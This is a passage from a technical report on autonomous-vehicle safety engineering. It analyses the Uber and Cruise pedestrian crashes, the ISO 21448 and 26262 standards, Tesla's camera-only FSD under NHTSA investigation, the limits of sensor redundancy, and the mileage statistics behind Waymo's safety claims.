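| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
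| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. It therefore could not detect that Herzberg was moving sideways and usually treated her as stationary. When a vehicle or bicycle classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that an object in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

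Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, without any alert to the operator. When it ended, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

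From 72 km/h, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, partly because the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. It therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. When the one-second delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would still have cut the collision speed to below 30 km/h, ignoring the brakes' response time.

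The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

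The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for most of the final six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

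After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a traffic light alongside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

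Cruise (2024) published a review of its conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car first detected the woman and correctly classified her as a pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. It tracked her until shortly after the Nissan struck her, when classification and tracking became intermittent. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The car sent its first braking command half a second after she landed, because it had detected "occupied space" ahead rather than a tracked pedestrian. It hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

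Cruise had programmed different responses for different types of collision, and the software used an object's last tracked position to infer which part of the car the object had hit. Just before impact, the lidars had a view of little more than the woman's raised leg. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software registered a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision Cruise had specified a stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map mislabeled the lane's edge.

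The car therefore moved off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman six metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped again because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The woman survived with severe injuries.

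Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the first impact would have prevented contact. This casts doubt on its conclusion that the car might not have avoided the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before that impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the 0.78-second figure to argue that the car had enough time, and the arithmetic supports him. But 0.78 seconds before impact was also when she landed in the lane, so a car that waited for her to land would have had to brake immediately. It needed to treat a person whom another vehicle had just hit, a few metres away, as a danger in its own path. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably not have stopped in time either, since people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

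### Detected, but not understood

| Type of error | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Could not classify a person against or beneath the car |
| Tracking and prediction | Ignored earlier positions after each change of classification | Lost the woman's track, then placed her at the car's side |
| Planning | Delayed braking and did not brake hard to reduce harm | Pulled over immediately after hitting a person |
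| Organisation | Relied on one poorly supervised operator, with factory braking off | Let the car move after a collision without human confirmation |

An ordinary detection test could have scored much of both encounters as successful, since Uber's radar detected Herzberg at 107 metres and the Cruise car recognised the pedestrian from the start. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tests a lidar detector under different triggering conditions, makes the general point that a detector's result cannot show whether a scenario is hazardous. Tracking, fusion and planning come between the detector and the car's behaviour.

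ISO 21448 was published in 2022, after the Uber crash, but its terms fit both crashes. Both cars had functional insufficiencies, some in performance and some in specification. Uber's unstable classification was a technical limitation. Its specification had gaps because it did not require the system to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks and included a rule that ignored their earlier positions. The triggering condition in the Uber crash was a person pushing a bicycle across the road between intersections.

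The Cruise car had a technical limitation, which was poor lidar coverage right beside it. Its specification was also incomplete, because it allowed the car to pull over without first confirming that nobody was underneath. The triggering condition was that another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian so close to the car that the lidars could hardly detect her.

The two scenes fall in different areas of ISO 21448's four-part scheme. Uber's was largely in the known hazardous area. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians during automated driving, and Uber trained them for such encounters on a closed course. Uber's engineers may not have known that a pushed bicycle would make the system's classification alternate, but they had chosen not to design for people crossing outside crosswalks.

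The Cruise scene as a whole was in the unknown hazardous area. Koopman recounts that staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. But it was much easier to foresee that a person hit by a car could end up beneath it, and Cruise had already written a procedure for what its cars should do after a collision.

### Would ISO 26262 have been enough?

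Engineers following ISO 26262 would have listed "fails to brake for a pedestrian" as a hazard, but would then have looked for malfunctions that could cause it. In Tempe, the software reset its predictions and delayed braking as Uber had intended, so there was no malfunction to find.

The German study *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) identified 103 scenarios that could lead to hazards. Of these, 55 had causes that might involve triggering conditions. The study excluded the other 48, mainly failures of control units and communication networks, as matters for ISO 26262. An engineer who analysed only faults would have missed about half the scenarios. The share of risk missed could be larger or smaller, because some scenarios are far more likely or more harmful than others.

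The mislabelled map is the main exception. Exponent found no software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. But a wrong label in a map is arguably a systematic fault, because it affects every car that uses the map. With the right label, the car would probably have stayed where it first stopped. An ISO 26262 analysis that covered map data could have identified this weakness, though not the misjudged position or the missing check for a person under the car.

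### Finding triggering conditions before a crash

ISO 21448 suggests several ways to search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, including examining requirements, the ODD, extreme values, dependencies between functions, and experience from the road. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists these methods and applies some of them to software that plans a car's path.

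System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in the German study, treats the car as a set of controllers that issue commands. Analysts ask how each command could cause harm if the controller gives it at the wrong time, fails to give it, or continues it for too long. For example, the command "pull over after a collision" is dangerous if somebody is under the car. Analysts can identify this danger without foreseeing that a Nissan might throw a pedestrian into the next lane. They then ask why the car might pull over anyway, and one possible cause is an error in its record of where the person is. However, STPA can produce more scenarios than a team can test.

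A fault tree starts with a harmful event and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the dragging in San Francisco, the tree would join three conditions with "and", so removing any one of them would prevent the dragging: a person is under the car, the software registers a side collision, and the map shows that the car is not yet in the outermost lane.

Standard fault trees are less suited to perception, where a single error is usually harmless but a series of errors can kill. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) therefore puts patterns of errors over time into the tree, such as the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle as the car approaches it. The method starts from dangerous vehicle behaviour and uses a model of the car and road to calculate which error patterns would cause it. For Uber's car, one such pattern would be "no correct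 path prediction until less than 2.1 seconds before impact". Developers can then limit how often the pattern may occur, which is more closely related to the danger than a limit on individual misclassifications.

Scenario databases organise the search differently. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with descriptions of roads and conditions to produce families of test scenarios with pass/fail criteria. The paper also proposes, but does not yet carry out, labelling a fleet's recordings in the same way to find out which combinations the cars have already met. Such a search could have helped Uber. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so its recordings probably contained many people crossing away from crosswalks.

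### Edge cases written by language models

Language models can also generate test scenes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes tests of a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The robot had learned to navigate by trial and error over 15 million training scenarios.

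One language model wrote each scene as a list of positions, a second criticised it, and the first revised it. The simulator then ran the scene 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions, or visited fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model wrote variations of the scene. Otherwise it tried something new. The researchers compared 512 of these scenes with two sets of 512 random ones, so each method produced 25,600 runs.

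The robot succeeded in about 80% of runs in the random scenes and less often in the generated ones, where it also had more collisions. The worst generated scene had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs of that scene, the robot hit obstacles 89 times, ran out of time in 15 runs and went to a wrong tile in seven. It had 144 collisions in another scene with a similar cluster, so Hodge and colleagues recorded such clusters as a triggering condition.

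The language models generally chose the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and some scenes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random methods varied both numbers. More obstacles and tiles make a scene harder however they are arranged, so the comparison does not show that the language models were better at finding unusual dangers. Random scenes with the maximum of both would have been a fairer test. The language models' scenes also covered less of the room, so the researchers recommend using them alongside random ones. Nothing in the room moved except the robot, so the method in its present form could not have recreated either crash.

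### Hazards that are on no list

No search of this kind can show that it has found every dangerous scene. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no absolute measure of coverage, and a database can only measure coverage of the categories its designers thought to include. Cruise could have tested thousands of pedestrian collisions without including one with both a raised leg beside the car and a mislabelled lane edge.

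UL 4600, the standard for safety cases, allows for incomplete lists and requires developers to keep checking their argument after release. They define safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, and revise the safety case when a measurement contradicts a claim. Betschinske and colleagues note that the monitoring ISO 21448 requires includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk made before release was accurate.

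Monitoring may reveal a hazard only after it has injured someone. Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring warning signs that do not depend on a collision. Uber could have counted how often an object near the car's path changed classification, and Cruise could have counted how often a pedestrian's track disappeared within a few metres of a car. But a company also has to act on what it learns, and Uber's operators already knew about the jaywalkers. Outsiders also rely on the company to be open about what it knows. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, yet its representatives did not point it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

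Developers can also design responses that don't require the car to identify the hazard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a car needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event takes it outside its ODD. For Cruise, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. A compulsory wait would sometimes block traffic and could be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. A general check did limit the harm in San Francisco. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged the woman up to 30 metres if it had not registered the mismatch between its wheels.

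## Tesla's camera-only system and the case for several sensors

The cars in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes had cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla's cars perceive the road with cameras alone, so when sun glare or fog blinds the cameras, the software has no other sensor data on what is ahead. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's software detects when this happens.

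The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla sells to car owners. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. Tesla warns in a footnote to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that FSD needs active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

Tesla's Robotaxi service is a separate product, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) treats the service's cars as having an ADS. According to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April 2026. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) counts Fort Worth, added in November, as the seventh city with no safety monitor in the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still uses the supervised version.

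NHTSA estimates the Robotaxi fleet at 1,000 cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that this figure includes cars that Tesla has certified in Texas but not yet put into service. The fleet includes Cybercabs, which started commercial service in Austin on 3 September and have no steering wheel or brake pedal (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If its cameras are blinded, a Cybercab has no driver to warn, unlike an owner's car.

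### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026 the count had reached nine, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric cars, describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

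In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react properly to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a failure to detect that the cameras are degraded and to warn the driver. Tesla developed software for this purpose when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. Like SMIRK's autoencoder, the software is a runtime monitor, but it checks for poor visibility rather than unfamiliar pedestrians.

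In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In each of the further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A late alert is of little use at high speed. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 143 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least 4.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

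Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version and is examining six more recent incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has claimed that "direct photon counting", a way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the degradation from glare.

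In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for the monitor's counts of correct and false alarms, and the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

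NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for eight of its answers, including the one on that document, from 12 August to 23 September. By early December the agency had neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

Nine crashes cannot show whether Tesla should have kept radar. They do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA is still asking for the mileage and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. There is also no comparison group of similar cars with radar. The alleged defect is a missing or late warning, so a recall could require a better monitor and leave the sensors unchanged.

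### Tesla's reasons, and the reply

Elon Musk mainly argues that sensors give conflicting readings. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose between them, and he considers this ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese portal Sina, adds that Tesla fitted its own high-precision radar to some Model S and Model X cars but dropped it, on the grounds that radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

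This can happen if engineers misjudge how good each sensor is. Suppose a camera measures distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a radar does so with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and their errors are independent. A plain average of the two has a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, much worse than the camera alone. Inverse-variance weighting reduces it to 0.98 metres, slightly better than the camera. So a poor extra sensor does harm when the software gives it too much weight, and the remedy may be better weighting rather than fewer sensors. Disagreement between sensors is also useful because it can reveal an error. If glare hides a lorry from a camera-only car, the car has no other kind of sensor to contradict the empty image.

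The second reason is cost. Musk dismissed lidar in 2019 as expensive and unnecessary. The cost argument is now much weaker in China, where, according to 试驾备忘录, lidar prices have fallen to around a thousand yuan and some cars that sell for about 100,000 yuan now have it.

Tesla's third reason is the amount of data its cars collect. In a post that NHTSA quotes, the company said that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". Those miles, about 206 million a day, surely include many unusual scenes. More data can teach a network to recognise a faint outline in mist, but it cannot restore a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image. Tesla also has to find the relevant recordings, and it told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform analysis of crashes with FSD engaged.

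Musk may be less certain about relying on cameras alone than his public statements suggest. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a summary of Electrek's reporting, Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

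Waymo and most large Chinese carmakers combine cameras with lidar or radar so that one sensor can cover conditions in which another is weak. Waymo's low crash rates are consistent with this reasoning, but they can't be used to separate the effect of the extra sensors from other causes. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, made a more precise argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras handle those objects well but are weaker in bad weather. In fog, a camera may miss a real object, while lidar may report a "ghost" where laser light has bounced off particles in the air.

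The last part is less convincing than the rest. A car can't brake for every false detection, so engineers filter out weak lidar returns in fog. The filter may also remove the weak returns from a pedestrian when the fog hides that pedestrian from the camera too.

### Early, feature-level and late fusion

How a car handles such a disagreement depends on the stage at which its software combines the sensor data. For example, if a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, directly below a low sun, the camera image is almost white there, but the lidar returns a few points.

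In early fusion, the software combines the sensors' measurements before it detects any objects. It might project the lidar points into the image, so that a pixel has a distance as well as a colour, and give the result to one network. The network then receives white pixels with a plausible distance, and its response depends on whether the training data contained similar cases. No hand-written rule handles the disagreement between the sensors, and the output does not show that they disagreed.

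Feature-level fusion uses a separate network for each sensor to turn its data into features, usually arranged on a grid that represents the road from above. Another network combines the features and detects objects. This network can learn to give the camera less weight in glare, but it can also learn to depend so heavily on one sensor that it performs badly without that sensor.

With late fusion, each channel produces its own list of objects, and a rule combines the lists. The disagreement is explicit, and engineers decide in advance what to do about it. Suppose that each channel misses one object in 1,000 and reports one non-existent object in 100 hours, and that all errors are independent:

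| The car brakes if an object is reported by | Missed objects | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 50 hours |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 500 | Almost never |
| At least two of three channels | 1 in 333,000 | Almost never |

The first two rows show why Musk's objection has some merit. With two channels, engineers can reduce missed objects only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A third channel largely removes this trade-off but requires another sensor and another network.

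Late fusion also discards weak evidence. Suppose one place in 100 contains a pedestrian, and the camera and lidar channels each give a particular place a well-calibrated score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, neither channel outputs a detection. But if their errors are independent, the two scores together imply a 98% probability that a pedestrian is there. A network that fuses the data early or at the feature level can use this evidence, which is one reason such networks often detect more.

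### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Separate channels also allow ASIL decomposition, which splits a safety requirement between two elements. This is how a pair of ASIL B Thor chips could serve an ASIL D platform. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels must add up to the original one. An ASIL D requirement can therefore become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Engineers write the first option as B(D) + B(D), with the original level in parentheses.

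Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself. If the requirement is to brake for pedestrians in the car's path, a radar channel that detects vehicles reliably but not pedestrians does not qualify as the second element. The elements must also be sufficiently independent, meaning that no single cause can disable both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. The team has to support this with an analysis of dependent failures.

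A decomposition holds for one safety goal at a time. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, each backs up the other against a failure to brake. But a malfunction in either channel is also enough to make the car brake for no reason, so preventing unnecessary braking needs its own protection, such as a limit on how hard one channel can brake alone.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a valid decomposition does not show that two fault-free detectors will miss different pedestrians. To claim that they will, a developer needs evidence about the detectors' errors.

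### One in a million or one in 20,000

Shared failures limit the benefit of a second detector, just as they limit the benefit of a second Thor chip. If two detectors each miss one object in 1,000, both miss the same object one time in a million if they fail independently, but about one time in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001) if 5% of each detector's misses have a shared cause.

The correlation between the two channels' errors is then about 0.05, which most statisticians would call negligible, yet it makes joint misses 50 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. It also slows improvement, because halving each channel's miss rate cuts independent joint misses by three quarters but misses from a shared cause only by half. At the original miss rates, the shared portion would have to shrink from 5% to 0.1% to reduce joint misses to two in a million.

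Shared causes are easy to find:

| Shared cause | How both channels could miss the same person |
|---|---|
| Weather | Thick fog hides the person from the camera and shortens the lidar's range |
| Training data | Both networks learned from recordings with few wheelchair users |
| Labels | Labellers worked from lidar points, so people with very few points are missing from both networks' examples |
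| Calibration | A bent roof rack turns both sensors by one degree, which moves a person 40 metres away by 0.7 metres |
| One SoC | An overloaded chip delivers both detections too late |

The labels are the most difficult item, because testing may not reveal the problem. If the same labellers prepared the test data, a person they overlooked does not count as a miss for either channel.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies calibration and software faults as cases where redundancy may fail. A calibration fault shifts positions while every sensor still appears to work normally, and a fusion network cannot correct this by giving one sensor more weight. Software can freeze or delay an image before fusion, making a pedestrian ahead seem farther away than they are. The paper therefore recommends dedicated fault detection and active calibration monitoring in addition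 to several sensors.

### Can anyone show that learned channels are independent?

Mobileye's 2017 paper needs independence to make testing affordable. Showing directly that a car makes a dangerous perception error less than once in a billion hours would take more than a billion hours of driving, as much as 3.3 million cars record in a year. The paper does not assume perfect independence. It assumes that errors are "approximately independent", which means that

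P(both channels err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

for some modest constant c. In a system that follows the majority of three channels, each with error rate p, the overall rate is then at most 3cp². With c = 1, a channel may err once in 55,000 hours and the system still meets the target of one in a billion. Developers can test that.

The result depends on how c changes as the channels improve. If a fixed 5% of each pair's errors have a shared cause, c grows as p shrinks. Each channel could then err at most about once in 150 million hours, which would remove most of the benefit.

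*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested the assumption that errors are independent, using simple networks that perform the same recognition task. The networks' errors were correlated even when their training data and designs differed, and training them to make different errors did not solve the problem. The researchers then imitated different sensors by showing the networks up to five views of three-dimensional handwritten digits. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to allow the reduction in test data that independence would bring. The paper says that its findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes independence. Public measurements of how often real cameras, lidars and radars miss the same road users are scarce, so the 5% in the example above could be far too high or far too low.

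Physically different sensors can still tend to fail together, because the same road conditions can impair both. Suppose that each of two channels misses one object in 2,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in fog, and that fog accounts for 1% of driving. Each channel then misses about one object in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same object about once in 40,000 encounters, which is 25 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog.

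This helps developers decide where to test. In 1,000 encounters in fog, each channel should miss about 50 objects, and independent channels should both miss only two or three of the same ones. If they both miss 25 of the same objects, they are clearly not independent, and a company can afford a test of this size. The same approach works for glare, spray or unusual clothing, but not for shared causes that nobody has thought of. Developers can therefore use tests to refute independence between learned channels, or to support it one condition at a time, but not to prove it for all roads.

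### What a single fused network gives up

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects to the common practice of combining cameras, radar and lidar into a single channel. The sensors' overlapping fields of view provide redundancy, but the paper argues that the sensors are not independent, because mud on the camera lens or metal plates that interfere with the radar can affect the combined result. The paper proposes separate channels, for instance one that can drive safely with only radar and lidar, so that the car can continue if another channel is temporarily unavailable. Mobileye has promoted such a design, with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar.

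The objection is correct about the safety argument. When one network processes all the sensor data, an error in that network affects the results from every sensor, so a developer cannot multiply the sensors' miss rates together. The developer can still argue from direct tests of the fused network, but that requires the much larger amount of data that separate channels were supposed to make unnecessary.

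A fused network may still be safer than two separate channels. Suppose the fused network misses one object in 5,000 and each separate channel misses one in 1,000. If the channels share 5% of their misses, together they miss one object in 20,000, a quarter as many as the fused network. If they share 30%, they miss about one in 3,300, which is worse. The two designs break even at about 20%, so the choice depends on the share of misses the channels have in common, which developers seldom publish. Developers can also combine the designs by running a simpler radar-and-lidar channel beside the fused network and giving that channel authority to brake. The two still share sensors, but the simpler channel can prevent a collision when a gap in the fused network's training causes it to miss an object.

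### Driving with a sensor missing

A fused network also has to work when it loses one of its inputs. UniBEV is a feature-level network that accepts camera data, lidar data or both. In its developers' 2023 tests on the nuScenes driving data, UniBEV had a mean average precision of 52.5% averaged over those three cases, against 48.7% and 43.5% for two earlier networks, MetaBEV and BEVFusion. A network's design therefore considerably affects how well it detects objects after a sensor fails.

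An average over the three cases is not enough for a safety case, though. A network that scored 65% with both sensors, 60% with lidar alone and 5.5% with cameras alone would also average 43.5%, but it would be almost blind after losing its lidar. Switching off a sensor is also an easier test than glare or dirt, because the software can detect that the data are missing. A dirty sensor keeps delivering data, and the network may keep relying on them.

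Engineers need to know how far away the car can reliably detect people in each degraded condition, because that distance limits its safe speed. If braking begins half a second after detection, at 7 metres per second squared, a car that detects people at 80 metres can drive at 108 km/h and still stop in time. At 30 metres the limit is 62 km/h. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla adjusted how FSD controls its speed in bad weather in version 15, released in November 2026. NHTSA has requested detection distances for fog, smoke and glare, which would let it check whether the car slows down enough.

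## Waymo's fleet: crash statistics and recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis that use cameras, lidar and radar and have no one in the driver's seat. By June 2026 they had driven more than 170 million miles, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo says its robotaxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it also filed at least five recalls, all for cars that failed to stop when they should have or entered areas they should have avoided.

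### How much driving proves what

The Poisson formula behind ISO's false-braking example also works backwards, from a clean record to a limit on the rate. The 95% upper bound on a rate of λ events per mile is the value at which N miles without an event would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

After a million miles without an injury, the true rate is therefore probably below three injuries per million miles. It could be far lower, but the record doesn't show that. If events do occur, the bound rises:

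| Events in N miles | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N |
| 1 | 4.7/N |
| 2 | 6.3/N |
| 3 | 7.8/N |

NHTSA estimated about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the 2024 human rate, and 283 million miles to show that it is below the 2025 rate.

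Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the fatality rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a distance of 275 million miles, which a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's pace at about two million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo would cover the same distance in 2.6 years.

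A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of having none, so it would probably fail a test that requires a clean record. Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. The relative margin of error on a count of k events is about 1.96/√k, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, which matches RAND's figure.

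All of this assumes the system stays the same, but Waymo changes its software every few weeks. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 had a defect that Waymo began to remove on 5 November, according to its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fleet drove perhaps 14 million miles in those seven weeks. Even without a death, those miles alone would show only that the death rate was below 21 per 100 million miles, a limit about 18 times the human rate.

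Discarding all miles driven before each update would be too strict, since most of the code and the car stay the same. But a developer who keeps counting those miles needs an argument about what the update can affect. The 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, which caused cars to drive past stopped school buses, a behavior few people would have known in advance to retest.

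### From an acceptable risk to a validation target

Under ISO 21448, the team applies the same statistics before release. It derives an acceptance criterion from a benchmark, as in the false-braking example. It then chooses a test method and converts the criterion into a validation target, a pass mark for that method, such as a number of kilometres without false braking. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the team must follow these steps separately for each hazardous behaviour.

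The benchmark depends on which principle of acceptable risk the team adopts, and the standard allows several. Under "positive risk balance", the system must prevent more harm than it causes. The French principle GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good as comparable existing ones. A third principle compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population, and a fourth requires developers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonable.

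The choice of benchmark can greatly change how many encounters a new robotaxi needs to prove itself. Suppose human drivers illegally pass one in 1,000 stopped school buses, and the best existing robotaxi passes one in 100,000 (both figures are invented). A new robotaxi would need 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass to show that it beats human drivers, and 300,000 to show that it matches its competitor.

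Teams can also build in a safety factor. If they demand half the benchmark rate, the required distance doubles. ISO's example has a second correction, for rear-end collisions that followed justified braking by a human driver. Each correction needs its own evidence, and a weak one makes the target less reliable.

One of several ways researchers have tried to reduce the mileage is to drive where the hazard is. If work zones make up 0.1% of a fleet's miles, 3,000 miles in work zones provide as much experience of them as three million ordinary miles. This reduces the mileage only for hazards that the team has already connected with a place or a condition.

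Another approach estimates the crash rate from near misses, without waiting for a crash. Suppose a car comes within one second of a collision once in 10,000 miles, and within half a second once in 100,000. If the pattern continues, it will collide about once in a million miles. This extrapolation treats collisions as extreme near misses, so it fails for errors that produce no near misses, such as when a software error makes the car drive smoothly past a stopped school bus.

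Developers can also replay old recordings through new software. This suits perception, because the recorded images don't depend on the new software's decisions, but it suits planning less well because recorded traffic can't react to those decisions. Finally, a team can count some evidence from earlier versions but give it less weight. There is no agreed way to set that weight, and setting it too high can hide a new defect.

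Betschinske and colleagues judged such methods by whether their effect can be quantified, what threatens their validity, which links in the argument are missing, and whether they work on a system whose internals the tester cannot see. They found shortcomings in every method. Continental, which paid for the work, would have had an interest in shorter tests, which makes the finding more believable.

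### Waymo against human drivers

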